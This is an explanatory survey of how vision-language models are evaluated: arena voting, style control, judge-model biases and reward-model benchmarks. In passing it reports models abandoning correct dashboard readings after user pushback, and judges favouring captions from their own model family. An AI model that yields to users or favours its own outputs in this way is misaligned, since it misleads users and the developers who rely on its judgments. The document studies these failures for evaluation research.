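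The scores have margins of error of 8 and 12 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 20 and 48 points, and the win probability is between 53 and 57 percent. The leaderboard also shows the ranks consistent with the votes, which are 1 to 4 for the Google model and 3 to 16 for the ByteDance model.

This ranking is no longer current. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol joined Vision Arena in October. Gaps at the top can be smaller than in the March example. On 22 November, the top two models in the text chat arena had 1527 and 1520 points (Arena, 2026), so the leader should win only 51 percent of votes against the runner-up.

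### VisionArena and WildVision

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) provides the main public collection of such votes, with 30,000 battles in VisionArena-Battle. It also includes 200,000 conversations with single models, called VisionArena-Chat. Both datasets cover February to September 2024. A third part, VisionArena-Bench, is an automatic benchmark of 500 selected prompts in which a judge model replaces the voters.

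WildVision is an earlier arena of the same kind. Its public battles compare with VisionArena's as follows:

| | VisionArena-Battle | WildVision-Battle |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 30,000 | 10,383 |
| Models | 17 | 19 |
| Languages | 90 | 28 |
| Share of unique images | 76.4% | 56.2% |
| Average prompt, in tokens | 90 | 58 |
| Average answer, in tokens | 394 | 132 |

The topics of ordinary conversations also differ between the two arenas. Chou and colleagues found that mathematical problems were the largest group in VisionArena, while descriptions of characters in images were the largest in WildVision. WildVision also had some very narrow groups with many duplicate prompts, such as one about rice leaf diseases.

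The 30,000 battles come from 14,031 users, about two each. Of these battles, 62 percent were in English and 86 percent ended after one prompt. In 61 percent, the model had to read text in the image. Diagrams appeared in 24 percent, homework or exam questions in 18 percent and requests for a general description in 17 percent. These categories overlap. Users picked a winner in 63 percent of the battles, declared a tie in 17 percent and rejected both answers in 19 percent.

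Chou and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by asking four doctoral students to judge a sample of English battles independently. Scores computed from the students' 516 labels correlated at 0.88 with scores from the users' votes. Three of the students also labelled the same 100 battles. Excluding ties, users agreed with the students 72 percent of the time, and the students agreed with each other 77 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56 and 59 percent.

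Anonymous visitors therefore agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other. With 100 battles, the margin of error on each figure is about 9 points, so the difference between 72 and 77 percent could be due to chance. But the students, like the users, gave their own preferences. If both groups like confident, detailed answers, they will agree even when those answers contain errors.

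### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Style control estimates this effect by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each $z$ is a normalised difference between the two answers, for example in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages. Each $\gamma$ shows how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The program fits every $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length coefficient accounts for part of a wordy model's success, and the model's strength $\beta$ falls.

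In VisionArena, answer length had the largest coefficient, 0.27 across all battles, while those for headings, lists and bold text were at most 0.05. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer has a 57 percent chance of winning, since 1/(1 + e^(−0.27)) = 0.57. For captions, the length coefficient was 0.46, which raises that chance to 61 percent.

Chou and colleagues suspect that length matters so much for captions because most models can describe an image adequately, which leaves style to decide the vote. The shares of "both bad" votes fit this explanation:

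| Type of prompt | "Both bad" votes | Coefficient for length |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 11.3% | 0.46 |
| Creative writing | 14.2% | 0.36 |
| Humour | 18.5% | 0.30 |
| Reading text | 20.6% | 0.25 |
| Recognising people, places or objects | 22.3% | 0.17 |
| Diagrams | 26.1% | 0.20 |
| Coding | 29.4% | 0.20 |
| Homework | 31.1% | 0.19 |

Length generally counted for more in categories where users rejected both answers less often (the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.85). This is suggestive at best, because there are only eight categories and they overlap.

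Style control changed the middle of the ranking most. The table shows the models that Chou and colleagues single out, with their ranks among 17 models before and after the adjustment:

| Model | Average answer, in tokens | Score before | Overall rank | Rank for captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 439 | 1046 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 10 |
| Reka Flash | 401 | 1000 | 11 → 14 | 11 → 14 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 363 | 979 | 14 → 15 | 13 → 15 |
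| Claude 3 Haiku | 342 | 1000 | 12 → 10 | 15 → 12 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 337 | 975 | 15 → 13 | 16 → 16 |

After the adjustment, models with long answers for their class fell in rank and more concise ones rose. The team suggests that some developers may be training their models to produce long or attractively formatted answers to win votes. But the changes in rank exaggerate the effect of the adjustment. Reka Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and a third model were within 2 points of each other beforehand, so even a small correction could reorder them. GPT-4o rose from second to first even though it wrote the longest answers of all.

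### When the longer answer is also better

A longer answer can win because it looks thorough or because it is more complete. Style control attributes both effects to length, so if a long caption wins because it covers more of the image, it removes some of the credit the caption's model earned.

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from text chat. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They looked at French conversations in which the user had picked a winner, and measured formatting, length, readability and vocabulary as they were when the user voted.

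The effects of the individual features were hard to separate. When bold text was the only feature in the statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 27 percent higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19 percent when the model also included headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11 percent after adding length and language features. Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and have headings, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others are in the model.

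Unlike in VisionArena, length (8 percent higher odds) had a smaller association here than bold text. The two studies normalise the differences in different ways and cover different tasks, so this doesn't show that French voters care less about length. The association with length was much stronger among battles with relatively short answers, where one standard deviation of extra length went with 45 percent higher odds, than among battles with long answers, where it went with 6 percent.

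The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. Compar:IA's public leaderboard offers style control as a setting. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

There is no sign that the adjusted ranking is a better measure of capability, though such a result can look like a correction because many people would expect GPT-5.3 to be the better model. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes. For 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation on the six other benchmarks they checked. All of these differences could be due to chance, and the comparison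 with the Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings. They also propose an experiment to test whether bold text itself wins votes, in which an arena randomly changes the formatting of otherwise identical answers. The same experiment is harder for length, because a longer answer has to add content or repeat itself.

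### Who votes, and on which images

Arena scores describe the preferences of the people who visit the site. The site required no registration in 2024, so little is known about these visitors. From the languages and prompts, Chou and colleagues infer that most users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology. They note that medical images, maps and questions from people who need help seeing are underrepresented. The team also removed images with human faces from the public dataset to protect privacy.

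More votes reduce random error but do not make the voters more representative. Arena (2026) reports over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, but these users choose whether to visit and what to ask.

The mix of images can change a ranking even if the models stay the same. Before style control, InternVL2-26B ranked 7th for captions but 10th for prompts that required reading text. If more visitors had asked for captions, its overall score would probably have been higher. Category leaderboards reduce this problem for readers with a particular use in mind. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that the site ranks models by the same method within each category, using only that category's conversations. The categories are captioning, creative writing, diagrams, entity recognition, homework, humour and reading text.

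The site also decides which votes count in Vision Arena. According to Arena's changelog, in September 2025 it began to exclude prompts that asked models with text-only output for a new image, and votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also filters out votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it.

Arena made a larger change in May 2026, when it started counting votes from ordinary conversations with one model. It turns 10 percent of these conversations into battles between two randomly chosen models. The new votes came with longer and harder prompts, but users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases as it does for style, by adding terms to the regression.

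### Private testing before release

Companies can also influence their scores by choosing which models to submit. On Chatbot Arena, a few companies tested several private versions of a model before its release and could withhold scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing only the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a margin of error of 12 points, or a standard error of about 6, the highest of 27 scores will on average be two standard errors, or 12 points, above the true value. On the Vision Arena leaderboard of March 2026, 12 points separated 6th place from 11th.

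In practice the versions differ, so the best score reflects both luck and a real preference among voters. New votes after the release remove the effect of luck but not the preference, which may be for the version's style rather than its accuracy.

Since September 2025, Arena has addressed part of the problem by marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The mark stays until enough new votes have come in. The label indicates that the score may still partly reflect luck, but it does not show how many other versions the company tried.

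The critics also found that the arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones. More votes make a model's score more precise but do not by themselves raise it, and the conversations can help a developer learn what voters ask and like. In March 2026, votes per model on Vision Arena ranged from 809 to 81,858, though much of this variation may reflect how long each model had been available.

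### A winning answer can be wrong

Chou and colleagues stress that their votes measure preference, not factual accuracy, although users may take accuracy into account. One of their examples is an internet joke with two pictures of a cat, captioned "Cat" and "√Cat". The joke is that the pattern on the cat's fur looks like a smaller cat. None of the three leading models whose answers they print understood this.

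The same joke appeared in a battle that LMSYS published. Gemini 1.5 Pro explained that the marking on the cat resembled a square root symbol, and Claude 3 Haiku described a play on words with one white and one black cat. Both explanations are wrong. A vote for either one would still have raised that model's score, and only a vote for "both bad" would have recorded that both answers failed.

Another published battle shows how errors can accumulate in a conversation. A user uploaded a photo of a car's dashboard and asked for the engine speed. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both answered about 1,650 revolutions per minute. The user said the needle was at 1,000, and both models agreed. When the user then asked "are you sure", Claude 3 Opus changed its answer to about 1,500 and GPT-4o said the engine was off. If the user had read the dial correctly, both final answers were wrong.

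Voters can't always catch such errors. Someone who uploads a homework problem may be asking because they can't solve it. VisionArena-Battle contains both answers and the vote for every battle, so researchers can apply the claim-checking methods described earlier to both answers and measure how often the winner hallucinates.

### Preferences that differ between users

A Bradley-Terry score also averages over people who want different things. Suppose half the voters like short answers and choose model A over model B 80 percent of the time, while the other half like long answers and choose B 80 percent of the time. The models get the same score, although almost every voter prefers one of them. A model that adapts to each user could please both groups, but a single blind vote doesn't test whether it follows a user's stated preference.

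*A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma, 2026) presents a small benchmark that tests whether a model picks the action that fits a user's stated preference. Each item consists of an image, a preference, a question and four possible actions. For example, the right way to arrange the books on a pictured bookshelf depends on whether the user wants them sorted by colour or by title. Some of the preferences are common and others are unusual. In one version of the benchmark, the image has lettered boxes around objects and the answers refer to the letters, so the model has to look at the image to know what the answers mean.

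GPT-5 mini wrote and revised the items. Five people then answered each of 128 items, and the team kept those for which a majority chose the same action. That left 76 items without boxes and 36 with boxes. The share of correct answers was:

| Model | Without boxes | With boxes | With boxes, common preference | With boxes, unusual preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 88.9% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
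| GPT-4.1 | 92.1% | 86.1% | 68.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 75.0% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80.3% | 63.9% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 43.4% | 47.2% | 56.3% | 40.0% |

The four strongest models did better on unusual preferences than on common ones when the image had boxes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the unusual preferences were more detailed and so pointed more clearly to one answer. The human participants also found those items slightly easier. The result does not mean that unusual preferences are easier to follow in general.

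The samples are too small for fine comparisons. With boxes, GPT-5 mini led Qwen3-VL-32B by three items, and the column for common preferences has only 16 items. GPT-5 mini may also have an advantage because it wrote the questions. The benchmark does separate weak models from strong ones. Unlike an arena vote, each item has a correct answer that depends on what the user asked for.

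## Judge models in place of human voters

A new model needs days or weeks of votes before its arena score is stable. Developers who want a score sooner can have a judge model compare the answers and use its verdicts to estimate what voters would prefer.

### VisionArena-Bench: from 500 prompts to a ranking

Chou and colleagues built VisionArena-Bench from prompts that users had submitted to Vision Arena. It ranks models in five steps:

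1. A program groups English conversations with a single prompt into topic clusters, using vectors that combine the image and the text. The team sampled evenly from the clusters to get 500 varied prompts.
2. The tested model and a fixed anchor model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer every prompt.
3. A judge model, GPT-4o, compares the two answers on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.
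4. The judge compares the same two answers again in the opposite order.
5. The Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into scores, as it does with votes.

With an anchor, ranking 16 models (including the anchor) takes 15 × 500 × 2 = 15,000 verdicts, whereas comparing every pair would take 120,000. But if two models both beat the anchor on nearly every prompt, the verdicts barely show which is better. This is probably true of many current models, since GPT-4 Turbo was already behind the best models of 2024.

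In October 2024, VisionArena-Bench's ranking of 16 models had a rank correlation of 97.3 percent with the live leaderboard. WildVision-Bench, introduced in *WildVision* (2024) with prompts from the WildVision arena, reached 80.2 percent. Judging by Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, VisionArena-Bench put about 6 of the 120 pairs of models in the wrong order and WildVision-Bench about 18.

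The comparison favours VisionArena-Bench somewhat, because its prompts come from the arena whose ranking it is supposed to predict. The choice of anchor doesn't explain the gap, because the rank correlation stayed the same when Chou and colleagues switched to Claude 3 Sonnet, the anchor in WildVision-Bench.

### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

A judge's ranking of models can correlate highly with the voters' ranking even if the judge often disagrees with voters about individual answers. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B on 70 percent of prompts, and a judge reverses three in ten of their verdicts at random. The judge then picks A on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of prompts. With 500 prompts the standard error is about 2 points, so A still wins almost every time, even though the judge disagrees with voters on about 150 prompts.

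Human votes show the same pattern. Vision Arena's users and the doctoral students who checked their votes often disagreed on individual battles, but the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.87.

A judge's random errors cancel only over many prompts, so they still matter to someone who uses the judge to pick the better of two answers. Systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, can distort the ranking. If voters share this preference, the bias will raise the judge's correlation with the arena.

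*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test vision-language judges on single items. The judges came close to human choices when comparing two answers, but diverged clearly from people when scoring answers one at a time or ranking a batch.

### FOCUS: damaged copies of good answers

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested much stronger judges on answers whose errors were known in advance. For the image-to-text part of their benchmark, FOCUS, they took 600 images with prompts from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each, and people reviewed these answers. The same model then inserted errors into copies of the answers, for example by describing a red car as blue or adding a statue to the description of a park. Annotators kept the copies that deserved a lower score and put those whose changes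 deserved no penalty, such as a paraphrase, in a separate group.

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each judged in three ways, and each way has its own definition of missed damage:

- Single scores: the judge scores the good answer and the damaged copy separately. It misses the damage if the score stays the same.
- Pairwise comparison: the judge sees both answers, in both orders. It misses the damage if it doesn't choose the good answer alone.
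- Scoring with a reference: the judge scores the damaged copy with the good answer as a guide. It misses the damage if it gives full marks.

The ranges below cover all four judges and, for the first two ways of judging, four versions of the prompt:

| Way of judging | Damage missed | Harmless change left the verdict unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 25–48% | 26–50% |
| Pairwise comparison | 12–23% | 12–23% |
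| Scoring with a reference | 15–22% | 17–26% |

An ideal judge would have 0 percent in the middle column and 100 percent in the last. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison because it missed less damage than the other methods. But pairwise judges also made the opposite error most often, preferring one answer in roughly 77 to 88 percent of the pairs that deserved a tie.

The two columns are similar, so some of the judges' apparent success at finding damage in the middle one may be a reaction to any edit at all. With the plainest pairwise prompt, for example, Gemini's verdict stayed the same for 13.1 percent of the damaging changes and 14.6 percent of the harmless ones. The judges may still separate the two groups better than these figures suggest, because the table doesn't show how far a score moved, and a blue car may lower a score more than a paraphrase does. The harmless changes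 also began as attempts to damage the answer, so a few may have made it slightly worse.

Models that judge only text have the same difficulty with ties. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve language models with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The models declared far fewer ties than the annotators did. On 8.9 percent of the comparisons, the five best models all gave the same verdict, and it differed from the annotators' verdict. In most of these cases, the models preferred one answer where the annotators saw a tie.

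More detailed instructions helped with single scores. When GPT-5.4 had to score several aspects of an answer separately, it missed 28.2 percent of the damage instead of 44.1 percent. Part of this gain comes from counting a change in any relevant aspect as noticing the damage. A general rubric without separate aspects mostly made the results slightly worse.

More reasoning did not reliably help the judges. Khan and colleagues repeated the tests with low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced missed damage when the judges gave single scores, but generally increased it in pairwise comparison. The researchers could not determine why because they had no access to the models' reasoning.

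Judges also explain each verdict, and sometimes an explanation mentions an error that the score doesn't reflect. Khan and colleagues used a second model to look for such cases in the explanations from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting every error mentioned there would have reduced missed damage only slightly, though more for single scores than for pairs.

A judge model's explanations are a weak check on its verdicts because they usually support the verdict given. In a sample from *PRIMEAPE*, people read explanations for verdicts that contradicted the human label, without seeing the answers being judged. They could identify the judge's verdict from 87 percent of the explanations, but only 2 percent indicated the answer that human annotators had preferred.

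### Informative answers and unused images

Two answers from different models usually differ in more than one detail. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) examined what decides the verdict in such cases. On pairs from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, seeing the image raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human label by only one percentage point, from 65.5 to 66.5 percent.

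They attribute this to judges favouring the more informative answer, the one that adds more facts, context or explanation. In one example, the question is about the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model, when answering the question itself, correctly said that the name could not be determined.

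To measure this bias, the team had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without the image. They then compared the judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs:

$$\text{Informativeness bias} = \text{Acc}(\text{people prefer the more informative answer}) - \text{Acc}(\text{people prefer the less informative answer})$$

For GPT-4o, this difference is 85.3 − 26.3 = 59.0 points. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o was right only 26.3 percent of the time, much worse than a coin flip. Its overall accuracy still looks acceptable because such pairs make up only 32 percent of the benchmark. If they made up half, its accuracy would be (85.3 + 26.3)/2, or about 56 percent.

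This test may exaggerate GPT-4o's bias, because GPT-4o both labelled the informative answers and judged the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not label the answers, had a smaller but still large bias of 40.6 points.

Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference, then compare the original answers with that reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8 percent, but an informativeness bias of 44.8 points remained.

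How much a judge uses the image varies greatly between models. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score single answers from 1 to 10, and then replaced the image with a black one. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the new one, their measure is the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

$$\text{Bias-Deviation} = \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

A judge that can no longer verify the answer should lower its score, so higher values are better. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning 0.68 and GPT-5.1 0.19. For an answer that originally scored 9 points, these values correspond to new scores of about 1.7, 3.6 and 7.5.

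A judge should arguably refuse to score an answer about a black image, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that were allowed to refuse. GPT-5 mini refused in only 9 percent of these cases, and its scores for the rest still hardly fell.

### Multi-Crit: separate verdicts for separate criteria

A single verdict also doesn't show which quality decided it. A developer might ask the judge which answer is more complete and which has fewer hallucinations. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can answer such questions separately. The benchmark has 425 pairs of answers, 299 to open-ended prompts and 126 to reasoning problems. Nine doctoral students compared the answers on criteria such as completeness, visual grounding, hallucination and clarity.

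The two answers about the kitchen illustrate the benchmark's three measures. Suppose annotators find the long answer more complete and expressive, but prefer the short one on hallucination because of the toaster. Hallucination then conflicts with both other criteria, which counts as two conflicts.

| Judge's choice for completeness, expressiveness, hallucination | All criteria correct | Trade-off recognised | Conflicts resolved |
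|---|---|---|---|
| Long, long, short | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Long, short, short | No | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Long, long, long | No | No | 0 of 2 |

Pluralistic accuracy is the share of pairs for which the judge is right on every criterion. Among pairs with a conflict, trade-off sensitivity is the share for which the judge gives different verdicts on at least two conflicting criteria. The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicts for which both verdicts are right.

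The best of 25 judges, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on every criterion for 32.8 percent of the open-ended pairs and 53.2 percent of the reasoning pairs. These figures are low partly because a single wrong criterion makes the whole pair count as wrong. On open-ended pairs, o4-mini averaged 69.7 percent accuracy on individual criteria, and each pair had an average of 3.3 labelled criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right for about 30 percent of pairs, which is close to the measured result.

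In 65 percent of the open-ended pairs that had conflicts, o4-mini gave different verdicts for at least one conflict. But it resolved only 43 percent of the conflicts correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

When instructed to consider only hallucinated content, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of open-ended answers, but it still disagreed with the annotators in about a quarter of cases. Its accuracy was 75.7 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for GPT-4o.

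Xiong and colleagues chose difficult pairs by discarding those on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality. Judges would probably do better on an ordinary sample. The selection may also have put these three models at a disadvantage compared with judges that weren't used to make it.

### Position and length

The order in which a judge sees two answers can change the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues reversed the order of every pair and found that the twelve text judges kept only 64.8 percent of their verdicts on average. In 15.0 percent of cases, a judge chose the answer shown first both times, and in 4.2 percent it chose the one shown second both times.

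Stronger judges were much less affected by position. Qwen2.5-7B chose the answer shown first in both orders in 45.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.0 percent for GPT-5, which slightly favoured the second position. VisionArena-Bench judges each pair in both orders, so a judge that picks the same position twice gives each answer one win. This prevents an unfair advantage but doesn't show which answer is better.

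The same judges preferred the longer answer in 64.9 percent of comparisons, while people did so in 60.2 percent. For overall quality, judges and people differed very little when the answers' lengths were within 25 percent of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

In the image-based test by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o was 32.9 points more accurate when people preferred the longer answer than when they preferred the shorter one. That length bias is much larger than the previous one, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that judges favour length more when an image is involved.

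Longer answers are often more informative. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Adjusting for length, as style control does, would therefore leave most of this bias in place.

Lee and colleagues tested length more directly by adding filler sentences to 200 answers without changing their meaning. The five judge models were more sensitive to this padding than to the order of the answers, and some strongly preferred the padded version.

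### Superficial changes to the image

Lee and colleagues also changed how an image looked while trying to preserve its meaning. In one test, a program altered properties such as brightness, contrast and orientation. In another, it added the question or a keyword from it below the picture. Neither change should affect the score of an answer, so the team measured stability:

$$\text{Bias-Conformity} = 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\; 10-y)}$$

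The average was 0.835 for the altered images and 0.874 for the added text. For an answer that originally got 8 points, these averages correspond to shifts of about 1.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. The real effect of appearance is probably smaller, because scores also vary between identical runs and some of the altered images were mirrored or upside down, which can make a correct statement about left or right false.

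The formula ignores whether a score rises or falls. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) found that superficial edits could raise scores and change which candidate won a pairwise comparison, although the judges in that study rated generated images.

### Favouring the same model family

A judge may also favour answers from its own developer's models. *PRIMEAPE* examined twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, and in nine of them the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest preference was GPT-5's for answers from the older GPT-4. But the pattern isn't consistent, since GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0.

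In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026), 12 vision-language models wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored the captions, including their own. A model that gives itself high scores may simply write good captions. The researchers therefore standardised the average scores for each judge, to remove differences in strictness, and then for each caption writer, to remove differences in quality. A positive value means that a model scored its own captions higher than the average judge did.

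All 12 models had positive values. When the judges also had human-written captions as references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, and the highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3. The values are in standard deviations, so they measure how unusual a judge's rating of its own captions is, but not how many points the judge adds to them.

One caption by Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned beehives and a beekeeper, although the image showed only wood. Most other judges scored the caption below their averages, but Gemini gave it full marks. A developer who used Gemini as the only judge would have missed this hallucination.

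Koyama and colleagues reduced self-preference by combining the scores of several judges. A weighted combination of five models had a self-preference value of only 0.15 and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did. But combining judges can't remove errors they share. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed more with one another than with people, and their majority vote was no better than the best single judge.

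## Testing reward models on preference pairs

A reward model gives an individual answer a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train other models or to pick the best of several answers. To test a reward model, researchers take an image, a prompt and two answers, one of them labeled as better. The reward model scores both answers and is right if the better one gets the higher score, by any margin. Random guessing is right half the time. Suppose the short answer about the kitchen photograph is labeled as better because the long one mentions a toaster that isn't there. A reward model that gives the short answer 1.2 and the long one 2.0 is then wrong.

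Reward models usually learn from pairs of the same kind. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ gives the win probability of the Bradley-Terry model. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 higher, this probability is 82 percent and the loss is 0.20. If it scores 1.5 lower, the loss is 1.70. Only differences between answers to the same prompt count, so a score of 2.0 on one image can't be compared with a score of 2.0 on another.

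Some reward models write a critique before choosing an answer. Ordinary vision-language models can also be tested as judges that pick the better answer.

### Which labels record taste and which record correctness

To build *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs that are hard for models in general. They took pairs from five existing preference datasets, had four small models judge each pair three times, and kept the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in most of its three judgments. People then checked the labels and removed pairs in which both answers were wrong or differed only in style, which left 932. GPT-4o proposed labels for another 318 pairs, on mathematical and academic questions, and people verified them. The public version has 1,247 pairs: 181 general, 749 on hallucination and 317 on reasoning.

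These labels mostly record which answer is correct. The main exception is reasoning problems where both answers were correct. For these, annotators preferred the more complete and logical answer.

Because of how VL-RewardBench selects its pairs, its scores don't estimate how often a reward model errs on ordinary pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, got only 19.1 percent of the hallucination pairs right, because the filter had removed the pairs that model could judge. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models scored above 95 percent.

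*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) puts correctness and preference in separate categories. For each open-ended prompt, three annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct and which was better. If exactly one answer was correct, the pair went into the correctness category (623 pairs). If both were correct or both wrong, it went into the preference category (654 pairs).

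In the other categories (knowledge, mathematics, coding, bias, toxicity and short visual questions), the labels record whether an answer is right. A bias question might be whether a pictured person is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is "unclear". For knowledge and mathematics, the team sampled ten answers from one model and paired a right one with a wrong one, so that style would give few clues about which was right. Experts then discarded right answers with faulty reasoning.

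The full benchmark has 5,211 pairs, but the public release omits the 500 toxicity pairs because of a restrictive licence. Most later papers therefore use the remaining 4,711 pairs, and the preference category makes up 14 percent of these.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 pairs that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew from their training dataset in *MM-RLHF*. Annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and then ranked all answers to the same prompt. A label can reflect taste, correctness or safety, and the benchmark does not record which. When several answers were equally good, annotators inserted errors to create a worse one, much as in FOCUS. When all were equally poor, they wrote a correct answer. The scores in later papers imply that the 170 pairs come from 46 prompts and that 25 of them are about videos.

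### Three scores from the same verdicts

Overall accuracy counts every pair equally. Macro accuracy averages the accuracies of the $K$ categories. The strict score, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues call ACC+, counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model orders all its pairs correctly.

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{\text{correct pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} \qquad \text{Macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{correct pairs in category } k}{\text{all pairs in category } k}$$

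$$\text{Strict} = \frac{\text{prompts with every pair correct}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

Suppose a small benchmark has two hallucination prompts with three ranked answers each, which gives three pairs per prompt, and two reasoning prompts with two answers each:

| Prompt | Category | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucination | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Hallucination | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Reasoning | 1 | 1 |
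| 4 | Reasoning | 1 | 0 |

Overall accuracy is 6/8, or 75 percent. Macro accuracy is the average of 5/6 and 1/2, or 67 percent. The strict score is 2/4, or 50 percent, because one swapped pair fails prompt 2. Random guessing also scores much lower on the strict score, since a random order of three answers is right only one time in six.

In VL-RewardBench, 60 percent of the pairs are about hallucination, so that category dominates the overall score. Li, Wei and colleagues therefore recommend macro accuracy.

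### Results by category

Four papers from 2026 report VL-RewardBench results by category. DT2IT-MRM comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, who also tested GPT-5.2. Proxy-GRM, from Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, writes its own evaluation criteria before it decides. VL-MDR, from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, scores the qualities that matter for a prompt separately and then weights them. The linear scorer comes from Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Scores are in percent:

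| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM (8B) | 63.0 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| Proxy-GRM (7B) | 68.5 | 93.1 | 60.3 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| VL-MDR (7B) | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Linear scorer (32B) | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 70.2 | 67.0 |

DT2IT-MRM scores 28 points higher on hallucination prompts than on general ones. VL-MDR has the most even scores across prompt types. The linear scorer has higher overall accuracy than GPT-5.2 but lower macro accuracy.

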